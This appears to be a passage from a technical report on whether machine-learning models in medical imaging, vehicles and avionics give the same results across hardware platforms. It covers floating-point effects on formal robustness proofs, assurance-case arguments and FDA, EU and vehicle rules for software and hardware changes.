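SONNX (Safe ONNX) is a working group in the ONNX community that is writing a restricted version of the format, called a profile, for safety-critical systems. Critical Software's *Dependable AI* lists Airbus, Thales and ONERA among the group's partners. Each operator gets a description in words, a formal specification and a C implementation, with a proof that the implementation meets the specification. A complete definition of Add would have to specify the result of 127 + 1 in signed 8-bit integers, where 127 is the largest value, or forbid such inputs.

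The work is at an early stage. In *SONNX*, a talk at a 2026 design conference, Jenn presented the group's method and initial results. The code published as *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* covers only some operators. Neither source presents a finished profile, so an applicant can use the definitions but probably cannot yet cite the profile as an established standard.

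Valot and colleagues object that few people in machine learning use SONNX's description format, and that the approach depends on qualified tools for importing and exporting models. The objection comes partly from within SONNX, since Valot also co-wrote a SONNX paper. To avoid the slowdown from fixing every algorithm, Critical Software suggests keeping the verified code in the laboratory and testing the fast version against it.

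Gauffriau and colleagues had earlier chosen another format, NNEF, from the Khronos standards group. An NNEF file explicitly lists every parameter, including the padding on each side of an image, so the difference between Keras's and PyTorch's max pooling is visible in the text. NNEF did not formally define when each instruction may run, so Gauffriau and colleagues added a definition using Petri nets, diagrams in which an operation can start only when all its inputs are ready. Their extension also covers a network split between, for example, a processor and an FPGA, with a proof that the parts together behave like the original.

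The extension does not specify the order of additions, because a single NNEF instruction can represent a whole convolution. It also excludes recurrent networks such as the weight estimator. Valot and colleagues later chose ONNX because more tools support it.

### Vendor runtimes for vehicles

Chip vendors offer special runtimes for safety-related vehicle functions. NVIDIA's TensorRT, for example, has a safety mode for the company's vehicle computers that accepts a restricted set of operations and runs the finished engine in a separate runtime.

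A safety certificate normally applies to a named release on named hardware, up to a stated integrity level and under the conditions in the vendor's safety manual. The team should check all four, and check every operation in its network against the list of supported operations. If resizing is not on the list, for instance, that step runs in other software and needs its own evidence. The certificate may also exclude the program that builds the engine, and the team then has to assess that program under ISO 26262's rules for tools.

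Even with a certified runtime, the team still has to compare the engine's scores with the workstation's.

### Choosing a remedy

The choice of remedy depends mainly on the size of the network and on who controls the processor. If a detector keeps different boxes on different platforms only because scores tie, it needs a fixed sorting order before any of the remedies in this table.

| | Hospital server | Vehicle computer | Avionics processor |
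|---|---|---|---|
| Typical network | Large, on a GPU | Medium-sized, often INT8, on an accelerator | Small, on a simple processor |
| Reasonable aim | Scores within a tolerance and the same decisions | The same decisions as the workstation, and bit-exact outputs between identical computers | Bit-exact outputs |
| First choice | Pinned versions, deterministic mode, no automatic tuning and one scan at a time | One saved engine for every car with the same chip and software | Generated C code with strict compiler settings |
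| If the comparison still fails | Higher precision, then a fixed-order library | Kernels with exact sums and the same rescaling rule on both platforms | Fixed-point arithmetic, or a justified tolerance |
| Cost in speed | Usually small for settings; 58% to 218% more time for a fixed-order library in language model tests | Small for a saved engine; a fixed-order library may be too slow for live video | Acceptable for a small network; seconds per image for a large one |
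| When to compare again | New GPU, driver or library | New chip, runtime or engine build | New processor, compiler or compiler setting |

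## Whether mathematical proofs about a network hold on the device

Formal verification, one of the methods EASA suggests for checking an implementation, can prove that a network has a property for every image in a stated region, whereas a test covers only the images that someone ran. Most verification tools model the network as computing with exact real numbers, so a property they prove can be false on a processor that rounds. Some newer methods include rounding in the proof, but their published examples use much smaller networks than those typical of imaging or vehicle perception.

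### What a verifier proves

The most common property to verify is robustness around one image. Given an image x and a radius ε, the verifier tries to prove that the network assigns every image within distance ε of x the same class as x. Testing cannot prove this because there are too many images to check. If just 100 pixels of a scan can each stay the same or become one brightness level darker or lighter, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible images.

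A complete verifier can, in principle, find either a proof or a counterexample in every case. MIPVerify is a complete verifier for networks that use ReLU, the function that sets negative numbers to zero. It turns the network into linear equations and on/off choices, and an optimiser searches the region for the smallest decision margin. If that margin is positive, the class cannot change. An incomplete verifier such as CROWN calculates cautious limits on the margin. This is faster, but if it finds no proof, the class may or may not change.

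### A correct proof that fails on the device

Suppose software flags a scan if its score is above 1.00. The score is 1 + 0.004a + 0.004b, where a and b are features of the image that lie between 0.5 and 1. In exact arithmetic, the lowest possible score is 1 + 0.002 + 0.002 = 1.004, so the software flags every such scan.

A machine that keeps three significant digits and adds from left to right flags none of the scans, because each addition rounds back to 1.00. A machine with the same precision that adds the two small terms first flags only the scans where those terms total more than 0.005.

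A verifier can allow for this loss, which is at most 0.005 per addition and 0.01 for the two together. If the verifier had to show that the exact score always exceeds about 1.01, it would not have accepted this region, and both machines would flag every scan in any region it did accept.

### False proofs from real verifiers

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) found such failures in MIPVerify. Jia and Rinard tested small networks for handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photos (CIFAR-10), with five ways of computing a convolution in PyTorch. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify could only just prove it robust, then searched the supposedly safe region for an image that the network classified differently. The search succeeded in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd's method failed in 32 of its 64 cases, and the other four methods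 in 8 to 18 each.

The search started from images at the edge of what MIPVerify could prove, so these results do not give failure rates for ordinary images. CROWN is more conservative and could not prove any of the darkened digits robust, so it produced no false proofs in this test. Jia and Rinard obtained false proofs from CROWN only with a network they built for the purpose.

Jia and Rinard argue that proving robustness for a radius of 0.1 and claiming it only for 0.09999 is not a reliable fix, because the verifier's error could exceed the difference. They suggest instead making every layer input a multiple of s₀ and every weight a multiple of s₁, so that every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. Each device can then recover the exact sum by rounding its result to the nearest multiple, whatever the order of addition, provided that the error is less than half of s₀s₁. If s₀s₁ is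 0.001, for example, one device might compute 0.34702 and another 0.34698, but both round to 0.347.

Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that a network's designer can also exploit rounding. MIPVerify wrongly accepted their networks as robust over the whole input range, whether it used Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK as its optimiser. They offer a simple defence against this attack, but argue that a verifier has to model the computation as the device performs it, including the order of additions.

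### Including rounding in the certificate

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, examines a faster kind of proof under floating-point arithmetic. A Lipschitz constant L limits how quickly the decision margin can change as the image changes. In exact arithmetic, if the margin is larger than Lε, no change to the image of size ε or less can change the predicted class.

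This check is cautious, so it might already have allowed for rounding errors. Murray tested that on an existing certifier that computes in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof. False certificates existed for 32-bit networks, but only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the normal radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search found none for ordinary test images. Murray then altered the weights to make rounding errors far larger, which lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The search then found 24 false certificates for MNIST, 204 for Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and 370 for CIFAR-10, and the certifier could not detect the change.

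Murray's new check subtracts two rounding terms:

measured margin − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin measured for the original image, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the device's margin for every image in the region. The exact margin for the original image is at most E₁ below the measured one. Moving to any other image in the region can lower the exact margin by at most Lε, and computing that margin on the device can lower it by at most E₂ more.

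The method calculates these terms layer by layer. Each layer can enlarge the error it receives by a limited factor, and it adds new rounding error. For a sum of n products, the new error grows roughly as n times the largest error of one operation. With CIFAR-10's 3,072 inputs, this error is about 0.02% at 32 bits but 150% at 16 bits, where the method can certify nothing.

The formula should also work across platforms, although Murray does not test this. E₁ could cover the reference platform and E₂ the target, so a margin measured on a workstation could support a certificate for the hospital's computer. With ε set to zero, the check would be the margin rule with a proven limit, and it would prove that both platforms give the same class to the one image being checked.

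The table shows the share of test inputs that Murray certified at 32 bits. For the last column, Murray also ran each network in 64-bit arithmetic and used the measurements to tighten the rounding terms.

| Task | Ignoring rounding | Including rounding | With 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
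| Particle collisions (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Handwritten characters, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Handwritten characters, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The loss on CIFAR-10 was large because its images contain more numbers, which makes them larger overall relative to the change that the certificate allows. The network's size does not explain the loss, since the 62-class network has the same architecture and lost only 1.16 points. On average, the rounding terms were 1.09 times Lε for CIFAR-10 and 0.08 times Lε for the 62-class task. If the margin is 0.50 and Lε is 0.36, rounding terms of 0.03 (0.08 × 0.36) leave room for a certificate, but terms of 0.39 (1.09 × 0.36) do not.

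Each certificate took a few milliseconds on a laptop. Murray found one other public tool for networks of this size, ERAN, and its 32-bit mode verified almost nothing on four of the five image models.

The guarantee depends on the device following standard rounding rules. Murray ran the networks in plain NumPy because TensorFlow replaces the tiniest numbers with zero, and only an extension without a machine-checked proof covers that case. The theory behind the certifier has a machine-checked proof, but the certifier is an unverified Python program. The theory does not cover merged operations or hardware-specific kernels. Murray also cites research showing that someone can build a model to behave differently on particular hardware, so even a certified model needs tests on the target device.

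### Treating rounding as a change to the weights

Backward error analysis treats a rounded result as the exact result of a slightly different network. On the three-digit machine, 1.23 × 4.56 = 5.6088 rounds to 5.61. That is the exact product if the weight is about 1.23026 instead of 1.23, so rounding has the same effect as changing the weight by 0.02%.

Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues (2025), in *Deterministic and probabilistic rounding error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic*, extend this to whole networks. In a layer that sums n products, the equivalent change to each weight is at most about

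(n + ℓ/κ)u

Here u is the largest relative error of one operation, ℓu bounds the error of the activation function (the function applied after each sum), and κ measures how sensitive that function is to its input. For 500 products at 32 bits, the bound is about 0.003% if the activation function adds little to it. A proof that a property holds for every network with weights within 0.003% of the stored ones would therefore also cover rounding errors, though Beuzeville and colleagues do not attempt one.

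They also give a tighter limit for rounding errors that average out to zero, which replaces n with λ√n. A larger λ makes the limit looser but more certain. Their experiments use λ = 1, where the formula doesn't guarantee that the limit holds with any positive probability, so those results only describe typical errors. For their fully connected network of 897,000 weights, 99% certainty needs a λ of about 6.2. The limit for 500 products is then about 138u instead of 500u.

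The analysis covers one input at a time, not a region, and assumes that no number overflows.

### Controllers that tolerate a stated error

In *Of Good Demons and Bad Angels*, Teuber, Lohar and Beckert (2025) first prove that a controller stays safe even if each output is wrong by up to δ. They then generate fixed-point code whose error stays below δ.

The researchers' simplest example is a robot that approaches a wall and can only stop or move forward. At the wall, the only safe speed is zero, so any error that increases the speed causes a crash. Letting the robot reverse solves this problem, which extra digits of precision cannot. They then proved a simple controller safe for speed errors of up to 0.25. A 32-bit version had an error of only 0.000005, far smaller than the proof required. Using at most 17 bits cut the running time from 68 processor cycles to 30.

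They found a similar flaw in an existing safety model for adaptive cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance from the one in front. The model assumed the car could brake at exactly its maximum rate, so they had to revise it. Verifying the revised version took 9.3 minutes instead of 2, and generating its code took about an hour and a half.

Another cruise controller chooses between braking, coasting and accelerating. Rounding will change its choice for some inputs, but the proof shows that the car stays safe anyway. This is more useful for safety than showing that the choice rarely changes.

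Teuber and colleagues accounted for rounding in the controller but not in nnenum, the verifier their proof relies on. Zombori and colleagues point out that nnenum gives up strict numerical reliability for speed.

### Which implementations the proofs cover

| Method | Does it cover any order of additions? |
|---|---|
| Jia and Rinard's fixed steps | Yes, if the error stays below half a step |
| Murray's certificate | Yes in the written argument, but the machine-checked proof covers only adding products one after another |
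| Beuzeville and colleagues' worst-case limit | Yes, though it may be much larger than the real error for some methods |
| Teuber and colleagues' safety proof | Yes, for any implementation with an error of at most δ |
| Teuber and colleagues' error limit for generated code | No, only for that code |

"Any order" still means ordinary sums of products, so Winograd's method needs its own error limit.

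### What the proofs add for imaging and vehicle perception

For most imaging and perception networks, these proofs can currently supplement tests on the target device but not replace them. The cruise controllers have about 12,000 weights each and Murray's largest particle-collision network has about 4.2 million, compared with about 25 million for the image classifier ResNet-50. ResNet-50 also has shortcuts between layers, which Murray's theory does not yet cover. Murray expects the theory to work for ordinary convolutions. Murray also notes that Lipschitz certificates already exist for billion-parameter models, but those certificates ignore rounding.

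Image size is another obstacle. A 512-by-512 scan slice contains 85 times as many numbers as a CIFAR-10 image. If its pixels were similarly bright, its overall size in Murray's measure would be about nine times as large. The rounding terms, which already rule out many certificates for CIFAR-10, would grow with it.

A certificate also shows only that small pixel changes do not change the predicted class. The class can still be wrong, and Murray's CIFAR-10 network classified only 57.74% of images correctly. A certificate for a class does not cover other outputs, such as the outline of a tumour or the position of a pedestrian.

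Proofs are more useful for a small network that acts on the results of perception, such as a cruise controller that receives distances from a detector. Teuber and colleagues' method can include sensor errors, so a proof could give the perception team a target, such as a maximum distance error of 0.25 metres. This target would not cover missed pedestrians, so the team still has to measure misses on the vehicle's own computer.

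## Arguing the case and keeping it valid after changes

An assurance case that relies on tests from the reference platform needs a replication claim, which states that results on the target platform agree with those on the reference platform. This claim is also the most likely to become invalid, because a new driver or graphics card can change the results even when the weights stay the same.

### A compact argument

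In an invented example, radiologists read 400 chest scans in a trial, with and without software that marks nodules. They found 84% of the nodules with the marks and 76% without them. The developer produced the marks on a server, but hospitals will run the software on workstations. Nobody will repeat the trial for every workstation, so the assurance case depends on the workstations reproducing the server's marks.

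| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim: radiologists miss fewer nodules when they use the product on the workstation | The three claims below | Radiologists use the marks as they did in the trial | Patients at a new hospital may differ from those in the trial |
| Reference platform: marks from the server helped radiologists | The trial, 84% against 76% | The trial used the released model file | 400 scans may include few small nodules |
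| Replication: the workstation produces the same marks as the server | Identical marks on the 400 trial scans and 3,000 recent scans | Each machine ran the kernels that its log lists | Few recent scans contain a nodule |
| Upkeep: the hospital's workstation still matches the tested one | A version check and 20 stored scans at every startup | Staff act on warnings | An update may affect only scans unlike the 20 |

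The doubt about replication is easy to overlook. If 2% of recent scans contain a nodule, 3,000 scans include only 60. If the workstation loses none of those 60, the rule of three shows only that it loses fewer than about 5% of nodules. If radiologists rely on the marks, losing 5% could cancel more than half of the eight-point benefit. Adding 600 stored scans with confirmed nodules would lower the limit to 0.5%. Unlabelled scans are enough to estimate how often decisions change overall, but not how often the workstation loses a nodule.

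### The deployment stage of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a University of York method for building an assurance case. The method has six stages, from defining the scope to deployment, each with a reusable argument. AMLAS defines a machine learning component as a model together with the hardware and software it runs on, so the platform counts as part of the product.

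The top claim is that the component meets its safety requirements in its intended environment. The argument for it has two branches, development and deployment. The deployment branch then divides into two claims:

- **Integration.** The requirements hold in every defined operating scenario once the model is part of the system. The evidence is a set of integration tests, on the real target wherever possible. If the team used a simulator, it must also show that the simulator represents the real system well enough.
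- **Operation.** The requirements continue to hold in use. The system must monitor for wrong inputs, wrong outputs and broken assumptions, and respond safely to them.

None of the nine claims in the deployment pattern states that the deployed model reproduces the verified one. Integration tests on the target partly fill this gap, but a few hundred driving scenarios are a poor substitute for the many thousands of images a team may have used to verify the model. The team can close the gap by adding a replication claim next to the integration claim.

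AMLAS also requires developers, during integration, to check their assumptions about the target hardware. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of computing power, since a large network may run too slowly on the chip. The same check could cover number formats, precision settings and batch size.

Near-ties fit in the AMLAS erroneous behaviour log, where engineers record the wrong outputs they expect and use them to plan the system's response. In one of the guidance's examples, a car decides whether a pedestrian is present by taking the majority result across several frames. That design would also tolerate a platform change that affects a single frame.

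### NASA's evidence for converted models

The NASA memorandum *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and colleagues, 2024), meant to inform the FAA, describes three forms of a model. The trained model becomes a finished "inference model", which developers convert into an "executable inference model" for the aircraft. EASA uses "inference model" for the aircraft version, so an applicant who cites both sources should define the term.

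The memorandum calls for evidence that the executable model keeps the finished model's performance, generalisation and robustness. One measure of generalisation is the gap between a model's error on training data and on test data. Developers calculate this gap for both models and compare each result with a limit. Suppose the limit is 1.5 percentage points and both models have a training error of 2.0%. If the test error is 3.0% for the finished model and 3.6% for the executable model, the gaps are 1.0 and 1.6 percentage points, so only the finished model passes.

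Agogino and colleagues do not require a classifier to be robust at its decision boundaries, because the class has to change there. This exemption is sensible for input noise. But two platforms disagree mostly near those boundaries, so an applicant who applied it to a platform comparison would leave out the images that matter most.

They also warn that randomness in training can hide conversion errors. If accuracy varies slightly between training runs, a small drop after conversion may look like normal variation. Comparing the original and converted models image by image, with the same weights, rules out training randomness as the cause. The memorandum does not cover how much evidence is enough.

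### Questions for an assessor

Many weak answers are true but do not support the replication claim.

| Question | Answer that should fail | Why it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Which platform produced each result? | "A GPU server." | Nobody can repeat the test without the versions, precision settings and batch size |
| How do you know which kernels ran? | "TensorRT was on the list of options." | The software may have fallen back to the CPU |
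| When did you set the tolerance? | "The largest difference was 0.004, so we chose 0.005." | Any result would have passed |
| How many decisions changed? | "Accuracy was 95.0% on both." | Changed decisions can cancel out |
| How many test images were near-ties? | "The test set represents our patients." | A representative set may contain almost none |
| Where did the comparison start? | "Both platforms received identical tensors." | It left out decoding and resizing |
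| What caused the largest change? | "It was only one image in 10,000." | One confident answer that changes can reveal a conversion fault |
| When would you repeat the comparison? | "When we retrain the model." | A driver update can also change the outputs |

### When only the platform changes

If the weights stay the same, the trial remains valid, and only the replication and upkeep claims need new evidence. After a driver or library update, the developer can start by running a varied set of stored scans and comparing the raw scores with saved ones. If every bit matches, the update probably did not change the arithmetic. Any mismatch calls for the full comparison. A new GPU or compiler will often change some bits, so starting with the full comparison is usually quicker.

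After every change, the developer should compare the new outputs with the original ones, not with those of the previous version. Suppose the tolerance is 0.001 and five driver updates each move a score by 0.0008 in the same direction. Each update passes when compared with the previous version, but together they move the score by 0.004.

Two types of cloud machine can each be within 0.001 of the reference and still differ from each other by 0.002. This matters if one type processes a patient's first scan and the other processes the follow-up.

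### When FDA expects a new submission

Many imaging products reach the US market through a 510(k), a submission in which the maker shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) helps makers decide whether a later change needs another one. It asks, in order:

1. Does the change only strengthen cybersecurity, with no other effect on the device? If so, a new submission is unlikely to be necessary.
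2. Does it only return the device to its cleared specification? If so, the answer is the same.
3. Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that the cleared device does not already control, or require a new or changed safeguard against such harm? If so, a submission is likely to be necessary.
4. Could it significantly affect clinical function or performance? If so, a submission is again likely to be necessary.

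A security patch for a graphics driver passes the first question only if it has no other effect, and the maker can't know that without comparing outputs. FDA also warns that an operating system upgrade may have unintended effects on drivers and other software. According to the software vendor Enzyme, the guidance lists compiler, driver and library changes among those to assess.

If the maker concludes from its risk assessment that a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, it must make a submission even if every test passes. If the maker concludes that the change could not, routine tests must confirm this, and the maker must go through the questions again if any result is unexpected. This applies to improvements too, so an update that helps the software find many more nodules may need a submission.

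The FDA tells makers to compare each change with the device as last cleared, which prevents small changes from adding up unnoticed. It also advises makers who cannot estimate the probability of harm from a software failure to judge the risk by severity alone. A measured disagreement rate supports part of such an estimate. Without that rate, a maker may have to treat every possible missed nodule as a serious risk, however rare.

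### Plans agreed in advance

A predetermined change control plan lets a maker obtain FDA's agreement to future changes as part of an earlier submission. Changes that follow the plan then need no further submission. FDA's December 2024 text includes "different compatible hardware, updated operating systems, or updated cloud infrastructure" among possible changes. The current version, which FDA issued in August 2025, keeps the same three parts. For a new graphics card, they might contain:

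- **Description of the change.** The maker may replace the card with another that runs the model at full 32-bit precision.
- **Method.** The maker runs 3,600 stored scans, including 600 with confirmed nodules. No score may differ from the cleared device's by more than 0.001, and no nodule may be lost.
- **Impact assessment.** The main risk is a missed nodule, and the startup check on stored scans limits it.

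FDA recommends that a plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test, so "any future processor" would probably be too vague. If a new card fails the plan's criteria, the maker cannot use the plan for it and will probably need a new submission. Departing from a plan generally makes the device legally adulterated and misbranded, so selling it is illegal.

A plan takes effect only when FDA authorises it together with the device, and changing the plan generally requires another submission. If a product has no plan when its graphics card goes out of production, the maker therefore can't write one and use it immediately.

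### The European test and vehicle updates

In the EU, the strictest change rule applies to products certified under the directives that preceded the Medical Device Regulation. Makers may sell these until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the type of device, as long as they make no significant change to the design or intended purpose. *Guidance on significant changes regarding the transitional provision under Article 120* (MDCG, 2023), a non-binding document from the group that represents the EU's national authorities, explains how to tell whether a change is significant.

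MDCG lists replacing an obsolete chip as a non-significant change, even if the new chip needs a new driver and adjustments to the device's software. Security updates and ordinary operating system updates are also non-significant. All of these examples hold only if the change does not worsen the balance of benefit and risk. Moving from Windows 10 to Windows 11 is significant if the maker has to modify the device's own software for it. The maker then needs a certificate under the current regulation before selling the changed version.

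UN Regulation No. 156 covers the process for updating vehicle software in countries that apply it. A carmaker must have a management system for updates and keep records of software versions. Before sending out an update, it must check that the update is compatible with the target vehicles' last known hardware and software, and assess whether it affects any type-approved system. Installing a recompiled pedestrian detector counts as a software update even if the detector's weights have not changed. The regulation does not set a tolerance for changes in the detector's scores, so the carmaker has to set its own.

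### A retired graphics card

Suppose a maker sells its nodule software on its own workstation, and the supplier stops making the workstation's graphics card, a 2018 model. The product has a 510(k) clearance but no change control plan. It runs in PyTorch, and its tolerance is 0.001. The figures are again invented.

The maker should first save the scores for all 3,600 test scans from a workstation with the old card, because nobody can produce that baseline again once the last old card fails.

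The impact analysis then lists what stays the same and what changes. The weights, the cut-off and the image preparation, which runs on the CPU, stay the same. The card, its driver and the choice of convolution kernels change. Unlike the old card, the new one supports TF32, the less precise format that PyTorch uses by default for convolutions. The maker decides to require full 32-bit arithmetic. It concludes that, with this requirement, the replacement could not significantly affect safety or effectiveness, and predicts score differences below 0.00001.

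In the first test, the largest difference is 0.004 and four decisions change. Three scans gain a mark, and one confirmed nodule loses its mark. This result is unexpected, so the maker has to reconsider its decision. The maker finds in the log that an installation script left TF32 on. With TF32 off, the largest difference is 0.000008 and no decision changes.

The maker goes through FDA's questions again. The change is not a security fix and does not restore an earlier specification. A wrong precision setting is a new possible cause of a missed nodule, which is serious, but the cleared product already runs 20 stored scans at startup and stops if any score is off by more than 0.001. The new card fails that check with TF32 on, so an existing safeguard controls this risk. If the maker had needed to add the check for this card, the third question would probably have led to a submission. Speed and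 clinical function do not get worse.

The maker must also assess the hardware change under FDA's companion guidance, because a positive answer under either document means a submission is likely to be needed. If neither assessment indicates a submission, the maker only has to record the analysis in its own files.

The last column covers the same product if it has an older EU certificate:

| Version of the change | United States | Older EU certificate |
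|---|---|---|
| New card, TF32 off | Probably no submission, but a documented analysis | Non-significant, because benefit and risk stay the same |
| New card, TF32 left on for speed | Submission likely, because of the lost nodule | Significant if the lost nodule worsens the balance of benefit and risk |
| New card that needs Windows 11 and changes to the product's own software for it | Depends on an assessment of each change and of all of them together | Significant |

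Under the older EU certificate, the maker must also follow the change-reporting procedure it agreed with its notified body, the organisation that certified the device. If the maker is unsure whether a change is significant, it should ask that body.

### Freezing the platform or updating it

A maker could avoid most of this work by freezing the platform, which means never updating the driver, libraries or operating system. The evidence then stays valid until the hardware fails. This suits an avionics computer with no outside connection and a good stock of spare parts.

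Delaying a security patch for months to preserve bit-exact scores would usually increase the total risk for a workstation on a hospital network. An attacker who uses an unpatched flaw could shut the workstation down or alter any result, while a rounding difference usually affects only near-ties.

Testing each update also takes little time by comparison. At one second per scan, the 3,600 scans take an hour. For an urgent patch, the maker could run the 600 nodule scans in ten minutes, release the patch if no result changes, and run the rest afterwards. The maker should keep the previous version ready in case the full comparison reveals a problem.

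### How much this matters beside data shift

A common objection is that platform differences are trivial compared with data shift, the change in a model's inputs between development and use. A new hospital has different scanners and patients, and a car drives in weather that its training images did not include. Agogino and colleagues note that conditions in use are rarely identical to those in development, and that models typically perform worse on inputs from a different distribution.

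The measurements partly support the objection. Even with the older brain software that Gronenschild and colleagues tested, a new workstation or operating system changed the measured volumes of deep brain structures less than a second scan of the same person did. In Shin's tests, changing the image preparation reduced accuracy far more than quantisation did. But Shin's INT8 classifier classified almost 4% of images differently on a GPU and a CPU, which is too many to dismiss without a test.

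Incident reports are unlikely to show how often a platform change causes harm. A missed nodule looks the same in a hospital's records whether the cause was an unusual patient, a weak model or a new driver. To identify the platform as the cause, an investigator needs the original image, a log of the platform that processed it and a way to rerun the image on the reference. If the product kept no such log, investigators would recognise few of these cases.

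Failing to check that a platform reproduces the developer's results weakens the evidence about everything else, including data shift. Suppose the software finds 93% of nodules in the developer's tests on its server, but only 90% at a new hospital. The developer might blame the hospital's patients and spend months collecting new training scans. But if the server finds 92.8% of the nodules in the same hospital scans, the patients and scanners explain only 0.2 points of the drop. The other 2.8 points come from the hospital's installation, and a loss that large suggests a conversion or preprocessing fault.

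This reply is convincing for a platform that nobody has compared with the reference, especially after a model conversion or a move to INT8. It is much weaker once a good comparison has found only tiny differences in scores and no changed decisions. After that, the team will usually help patients more by spending another month on scans from new hospitals than on the remaining score differences.
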